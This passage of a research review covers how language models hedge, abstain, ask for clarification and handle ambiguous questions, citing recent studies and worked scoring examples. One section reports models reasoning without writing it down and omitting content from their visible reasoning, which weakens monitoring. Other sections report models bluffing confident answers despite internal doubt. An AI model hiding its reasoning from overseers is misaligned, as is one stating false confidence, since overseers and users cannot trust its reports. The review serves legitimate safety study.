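In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied hedging in models trained without human feedback. They trained a 318-million-parameter model entirely on Classical Chinese, then gave it 92 prompts about real historical events, 92 about invented ones and 92 that added an invented detail to a real event. In one of the mixed prompts, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in life, and then presents the art of flying.

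Perplexity, which is higher for text the model predicts less well, averaged 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for the mixed cases. The model had therefore learned something about which people and events belong together.

The model hedged more often on familiar kinds of question (8.3 per cent of responses) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5 per cent). Chen and colleagues call this difference only suggestive, because it comes from seven successive stages of a single training run. They found no sign that hedging increased with ignorance, either in this model or in seven English and Japanese models with up to 1.56 billion parameters. But all of the eight models except the two smallest Japanese ones gave real history a lower perplexity than invented history.

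A model might hedge more on topics it knows more about because of how people hedge in its training text. In Classical Chinese, an official may tell the emperor "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. A model trained to predict such text learns that the phrase belongs in formal replies, whatever the speaker knows.

Next-token training in general has the same problem. Hedges copied from human text are appropriate on topics where people and models tend to be ignorant of the same things. On other topics, nothing in the training text links expressions of doubt to gaps in the model's own knowledge. The model could have an internal signal that something is unfamiliar without learning to connect it to "I don't know".

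Later training can provide that connection if it uses the model's own right and wrong answers. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3 to state well-calibrated confidence in words. That work supports their view that expressing ignorance requires explicit training. Their own experiment can't establish this, because they tested only small models and gave none of them such training. Perplexity is calculated from output probabilities, so the experiment also doesn't show that the model has a separate internal representation of its ignorance. The invented events might also be less predictable because they are less plausible.

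### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may include doubts that the final answer omits. A model working on the oats question might write that it is unsure of the year and then check its calculation. If later steps depend on that sentence, the doubt is part of the reasoning and not just a comment on it. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities varied with the reasoning a model had just written, which suggests that such text can affect what the model writes next.

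Written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models invented explanations for answers that had depended on misleading features of the prompt. Researchers can test a written doubt by deleting or reversing it and letting the model continue. If neither the answer nor the model's confidence changes, the doubt probably had little influence.

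Models' visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests frontier models before release, reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that one model solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about 6 minutes. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

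These findings make the absence of written doubt weaker evidence of confidence, because a model that can solve a long problem without writing anything down might also compute and reject several answers without mentioning them. They do not show that models omit doubts from their text in ordinary use. Researchers can look for rejected answers in the hidden states of open-weight models, but users of commercial models usually see only the text.

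## What it would take to keep ambiguity as the final answer

Most training and grading reward a model for giving one answer. When a question has two readings, the model's reply may therefore mention only one, even if its hidden states contain both.

### Four replies to an unsettled question

Researchers often use "abstention" for several kinds of reply. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any reply that avoids answering directly as abstention, whether it admits ignorance, adds caveats or points out what is missing. That is reasonable for a test of bluffing, but these replies suit different situations. Some are terminal answers, which the model offers as complete, while a clarifying question is a step towards a later answer.

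| Reply | Terminal? | Right when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Yes | An answer exists, but the model lacks it and can't look it up | The model never learned the price of the oats |
| A clarifying question | No | The asker has the missing detail and can supply it | "Which tournament do you mean?" |
| Each reading with its answer | Yes | There are few readings and the model knows the answers | "Spain won the 2010 World Cup final and Germany won in 2014" |
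| "The evidence leaves this open" | Yes | Neither the asker nor a search could settle the matter | Two letters give different prices for the oats, and the ledger is lost |

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, list four conditions for asking a clarifying question: a direct answer would have been wrong, the user can answer the question, the model can't manage without the user's reply, and the model knows the answer once it has that reply. The last condition rules out asking which football tournament the user meant if the model knows no football results.

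Listing the possible readings of a request avoids the extra exchange that a clarifying question requires. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example of a database request to "show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Software can run both queries without waiting for a person. Saparina and Lapata cap the list at five readings and suggest that a clarifying question may be better when there are more.

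According to *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people working together on a task rarely ask about ambiguous wording and prefer to act on an assumption. Guessing like this is reasonable when a mistake does little harm and is soon noticed.

"The evidence leaves this open" is a stronger claim than "I don't know" because it covers all the available evidence. It is false if the ledger survives and the model hasn't read it.

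### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess in exams. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is above 0.

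Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit for "I don't know", but perhaps less than for an answer rated fair despite containing invented facts. Training a model to score well on such tests rewards bluffing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

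Their remedy is to subtract t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer and to state the confidence threshold t in the instructions. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 makes a mistake cost 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it cost 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a cost of 2, but the formula gives 3.) A model must also be able to apply the threshold, which the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested did with varying success.

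### The same calculation for two readings

Kalai and colleagues leave ambiguity out of their analysis. They define errors by the prompt and reply alone, so their framework can't cover cases where a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones.

But their calculation extends easily to a simple case. Suppose someone asks "Who won the deciding match?", and the model assigns a 60 per cent chance to their meaning the 2010 World Cup final and a 40 per cent chance to the 2014 final. The model can correctly name both winners. If it answers only Spain, the 2010 winner, its expected score is (0.6 − t)/(1 − t) points. If it names both winners, its reply always includes the one the asker wanted, so it earns a fixed credit c. The table shows how large c must be for naming both winners to score higher than either answering only Spain or abstaining.

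| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for "Spain" | Credit needed for naming both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | more than 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | more than 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0 | more than 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | more than 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | more than 0 |

Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, then, naming both answers must score more than 0.6 of a point to beat committing to one. Dividing the point equally between the listed answers gives only 0.5, so the model still does better by committing. Dividing the point can never favour a list, because the most likely of n readings always has a probability of at least 1/n.

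Some graders accept the right answer to any reading. "Spain" then always earns full credit, and adding "Germany" earns nothing more. If a grader instead gives full credit to any list that includes the intended answer, the model could list every champion it can generate. A grader therefore needs a way to identify the reasonable readings and penalise answers based on others.

The required credit rises if the model might be wrong about the winners. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure of each, its errors are independent, and the grader requires both to be right. Committing to one answer scores an average of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 under right-or-wrong grading, while naming both scores 0.81c, so the credit c must exceed about 0.67 for naming both to score higher.

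A clarifying question scores zero on a test that ends after one reply. In a real conversation, it could lead to a full point, minus a penalty for delaying the user. Asking would score higher than committing to Spain as long as that penalty was below 0.4.

### What models do by default

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail. For example, a question about how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg/kg omits the dog's weight.

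Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. They also compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average, and reduced it in mathematics and science too. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

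The researchers also followed Tülu 3, an openly documented model, through its training. Abstention generally improved while the model learned from example replies and human preferences, but fell during the final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account, but such incentives can't be the whole explanation, because abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply in the first stage.

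*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All of them were worse at abstaining than the 83 people in a comparison study. The gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained was also larger than in versions of the same models without reasoning training. The models had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but they kept reasoning.

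Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often models abstain after recognising that information is missing. For 52.9 per cent of underspecified questions, Qwen3-30B-Thinking's reasoning noted the missing information, but the model abstained on only 21.1 per cent. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but do not say so.

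Models rarely respond to ambiguity either. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. The models typically answered more than 95 per cent of the time. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer. When Baan and colleagues gave six other models AmbigQA questions without special instructions, the models clarified or abstained on 3 per cent.

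Su and Cardie argue that the models know about the ambiguity but don't show it, because most of the models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. But the models were worse at recognising clear questions and often called them ambiguous, so some of their apparent knowledge is just a tendency to answer "ambiguous".

The models in Su and Cardie's study, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *TIAR* that newer commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, handled questions with no known answer worse than an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that was trained to abstain. These studies don't cover the strongest models of December 2026.

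### Showing a model its own answers

A single reply doesn't show how much a model's answers vary. Baan and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and put them in a new prompt to make this variation visible. The model then had to decide whether to answer, abstain or ask for clarification. If it asked, another model played the user, based on a particular reading of the question. The first model could then repeat this process before its final reply.

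With the best prompt for each model, accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Qwen3-8B improved from 33.1 to 60.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 59.1 to 69.8 per cent. These figures exclude questions the model abstained on, and most of the Qwen models' gain came from skipping questions they would have got wrong.

The models were much worse at telling ambiguity from missing knowledge. Of the questions they chose to clarify, 55 to 64 per cent were ambiguous, depending on the model, compared with 52 to 55 per cent of those they answered directly. When its sampled answers conflicted, a model sometimes invented an ambiguity to explain them. For example, if its answers named different actors for the same role, it might attribute the difference to the film having several adaptations.

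The method also works only if the samples include more than one reading. Saparina and Lapata found that repeated sampling did not recover the range of readings that ambiguous requests allow. If all ten samples say "Spain", they give the model no indication that the question could refer to another final.

### Training a model to list readings

Saparina and Lapata instead trained Qwen3 4B to write out each reading of a question with its answer. For ambiguous questions, the reward was recall, the share of the valid answers that the model gave. For clear questions, it was mainly precision, the share of the model's answers that were valid. The training data had to include the valid answers, but not descriptions of the readings.

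This reward removes the incentive to commit to one answer. When a question has two valid answers, giving both earns 1 and giving one earns 0.5. When the question is clear, giving one answer earns 1 and giving two earns 0.5. If q is the probability that the question is ambiguous, giving two answers earns 0.5 + 0.5q on average and giving one earns 1 − 0.5q, so giving two is better whenever q is above one half.

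The table shows how often each model found every valid answer to an ambiguous question. The first dataset contains questions about passages, and the others contain database requests. None of the models were trained on AmbiQT.

| Method | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, instructions only | 45.5% | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, instructions only | 45.5% | 18.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on example answers | 20.3% | 58.8% | 9.1% |
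| Qwen3 4B, trained with the reward | 61.0% | 74.1% | 49.1% |

The result on AmbiQT suggests that the model learned something more general than the patterns in its training set. In a separate check, people judged that about 90 per cent of the stated interpretations matched the answers given with them.

But the model also lists too many answers. For clear questions in Abg-CoQA, only 40.7 per cent of its answers were valid, almost the same as before training. The training data had three ambiguous examples for every clear one, which may have done too little to discourage extra answers. The model also gives no weights, so a reader can't tell a 60/40 split from a 95/5 split.

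### Rewards for abstaining

Several methods change the reward so that abstaining can score higher than answering. Pan and colleagues start from a scheme that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering scores 2p − 1 on average, so the model should abstain when p is below 0.5. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5.

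The paper's own method adjusts the incentive to abstain for each question. During training, the model responds to every question eight times, either answering or abstaining. If p̂ is the share of its answers that are correct, the method adds 1 − 2p̂ to the training signal for abstaining. For example, if the model answers six times and gets two right, the method adds 1/3. The method did better than the fixed scheme on only 17 of 31 test sets.

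Ambiguity can also lower p̂. If the grader accepts only Spain and the model sometimes outputs Germany, the method classifies the question as too hard and encourages "I don't know", even though the model can name both winners.

Gu and colleagues trained models to write a verdict on whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. If the verdict is no, the model must abstain. The table compares this method with the untrained models and with an instruction to check for missing information first.

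| Result | DeepSeek 14B: untrained | Instructed | Trained | Qwen3-30B: untrained | Instructed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed missing information | 45.3% | 56.5% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| Abstained | 18.6% | 52.7% | 88.5% | 21.1% | 65.8% | 72.4% |
| Correct on answerable questions | 91.8% | 89.1% | 86.8% | 97.5% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

When the trained models detected a gap, they abstained more than 99 per cent of the time. For Qwen, though, training improved the detection of gaps no more than the instruction did. It mainly made the model abstain when it detected one. Both models also lost some accuracy on answerable questions. The verdict has only two values and treats a question with no supported answer the same as one with several, so it can't express ambiguity.

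Tsvilodub and colleagues penalise reasoning that continues after the model has worked out whether information is missing. In models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the penalty improved abstention by 14.7 per cent on average and shortened reasoning by 44 per cent.

A reward can also include calibration. Damani and colleagues argued in 2025 for going beyond right-or-wrong rewards so that models learn to reason about their uncertainty. One simple version subtracts a squared error:

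reward = y − (s − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the model's stated confidence. With a 60 per cent chance of being right, a model that states 0.6 expects 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, while one that claims certainty expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The model therefore does best by stating its actual confidence. But "Spain, 60 per cent" doesn't say whether the other 40 per cent reflects doubt about the result or about the question. To reward a held ambiguity, the grader would have to score the weights on all the readings.

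### Ambiguity relative to what the model knows

A question can have readings that a model has never encountered. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They define world ambiguity as the number of valid answers and model ambiguity as the number of those answers that the model can give. In their scheme, a model should abstain if it can give no valid answer, answer if it can give one, and ask for clarification if it can give more than one.

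To estimate this number, the researchers ask the model to list all plausible answers. For each answer, the model writes a version of the question for which only that answer is correct. The model then answers the new question several times, and the researchers keep the original answer if the model gives it often enough. An answer that the model can't recover from its own clarification probably doesn't correspond to a reading it knows.

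They tested four models, the strongest of which was GPT-5.5. Their method recovered the model's set of answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and in most settings it chose better between answering, clarifying and abstaining. Simply telling the models the rule helped little. The estimates are still rough. For GPT-5.5 on AmbigQA, the method found exactly the right set for only 19.9 per cent of questions.

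The scheme seems wrong for a model that can identify a reading but can't answer the question under that reading. If a model can identify both the 2010 and 2014 finals but can name only the 2010 winner, the scheme has it answer "Spain". A better reply would be "Spain, if you mean 2010. I don't know who won in 2014." Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out such readings. Like semantic entropy, it also fails to detect errors that a model makes consistently.

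### A separate output channel

Some proposals represent uncertainty explicitly in the model's output. *I Don't Know* (2024) adds a token to the vocabulary that stands for lack of knowledge, and training moves probability to this token when the model is unsure of the next word. If the model was about to continue "Paris is the capital of" with "Germany", it should produce the new token instead. The token's probability provides a measure of having no basis for an answer, which the next-token distribution normally lacks. But a model can also be unsure of the next word because many continuations are acceptable, so the token may also appear when no knowledge is missing. An ambiguous question would need a different representation, such as a weight for each reading.

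Another option is to leave the text unchanged and display uncertainty beside it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an interface that colours each word by 1 minus its probability, averaging across tokens when a word has several. A reader would see that "Spain" had an uncertainty of 0.4 but not that the alternative was Germany. *U-Space* (2026) separates kinds of uncertainty by reading the model's internal states as it reasons. It scores each token on each category of uncertainty and combines the scores so that a low score in one can't cancel a high score in another.

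However, a trained label may be just another learned phrase. Saparina and Lapata's model sometimes gave "The question is ambiguous" as a reading, with "Unknown" as the answer. A few training examples had "Unknown" as a valid answer, and the model learned to overuse it.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* offers some evidence that models trained to produce its labels learn more than a format. Training a model to state its confidence barely changed how it produced the word "Confidence", but changed the number that followed. Training it to write an uncertainty marker changed its predictions over a wider stretch of text around the marker. These results do not show that the label depends on an epistemic state, since a model could also learn to choose the number from how obscure a question sounds.

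Whether the label reflects what a model represents depends partly on how the label was trained. The training for the new token in *I Don't Know* and the rewards used by Pan and colleagues depend on the model's own predictions or successes, so two models with different knowledge would learn to apply the label to different questions. Saparina and Lapata's reward uses the same valid answers for every model, so it can teach a model which questions people find ambiguous without linking the label to what that model represents.

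### How a written token commits the rest of the reply

*Certain but not Probable?* (2025) points out that the probability of each token depends on the model's earlier output as well as on the prompt. In the World Cup example, the model might give "Spain" a probability of 0.6 and "Germany" 0.4 as the first word of its reply. If the sampling program picks "Spain", the model may give "in 2010" a probability of 0.99, because the text now fits only one of the two finals. An interface that colours words by their uncertainty would make the rest of the sentence look almost certain.

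If the program always picks the most probable token, every reply will name Spain. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, about four replies in ten will name Germany. Either way, a reply that gives only one name doesn't show the split.

Even after opening with "Spain", the model can continue "in 2010, and Germany in 2014", and the hidden states at the question still carry whatever they held before the reply began. But training text seldom gives a second answer after a definite opening. The model can more easily keep both readings in the reply if it opens by indicating that there is more than one, as in "That depends on the year".

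Written reasoning can commit a model in the same way. If the model fills a gap in a problem with an invented number, it can treat that number as given in later steps. Gu and colleagues' method uses this effect to encourage abstention by making the model write its verdict first. But a wrong verdict also commits the model, which may be why the trained models declined to answer 5 to 8 per cent of the answerable questions.

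### Behavioural tests of a held ambiguity

If a model really holds both readings of an ambiguous question, it should still give both when the question is reworded. For example, it should list the same finals whether someone asks "Who won the deciding match?" or "Which side won the decider?" None of these studies reports such a test. The closest results come from changing the instructions. In Su and Cardie's study, models called many questions ambiguous when asked to judge them but ignored the ambiguity when asked to answer. In Baan and colleagues' experiment, how often a model asked for clarification varied considerably between prompts, though less for Gemini than for the others.

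The model should also keep both readings when it is pressed to choose one. If told to name one winner, it can reasonably say "Spain". If it still holds both readings, it should accept odds that match a 60 per cent chance, and name both finals again once it no longer has to choose. A model that had settled on 2010 would bet as though it were certain. These studies did not test this either.

The weights a model gives each interpretation should also follow the evidence. Researchers could test this by varying how much of the preceding text concerns each interpretation and checking whether the model's stated weights shift gradually. So far there is only indirect evidence. When Baan and colleagues showed Qwen3-14B and Gemini their own samples, the models clarified or abstained more often as the samples became more varied. But any reader of those prompts could have made the same judgement. When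 the samples were not shown, the models' choices did not follow the variation in the samples.

Researchers have tested whether supplying the missing detail resolves an ambiguity. After a clarifying exchange, the semantic entropy of new answers fell by 54 per cent for Gemini and by 14 to 20 per cent for four of the other models, but by only 1.7 per cent for OLMo3-7B. Baan and colleagues attribute some of the small reductions to missing knowledge, since a model that hasn't learned who won in 2014 will still give varying answers once the year is specified.

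Some models also favoured one reading even when the question specified another. When the question specified one reading, Gemini gave the right answer 68.7 per cent of the time, but 74.2 per cent of its answers were right for at least one reading of the original question. So in about 5 per cent of cases, its answer was right only for a reading that the user had ruled out.

Tang and colleagues' procedure tests resolution in the opposite direction, from an answer to a clarification and back. Discarding the answers that their clarifications did not lead back to made the remaining list more accurate in nearly every setting, especially for smaller models. Many of the alternatives a model first listed were therefore not readings it could resolve. Neither study reports what happens when the user supplies an irrelevant detail, such as the price of a ticket to the match. Such a detail should leave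 both readings and their weights unchanged.
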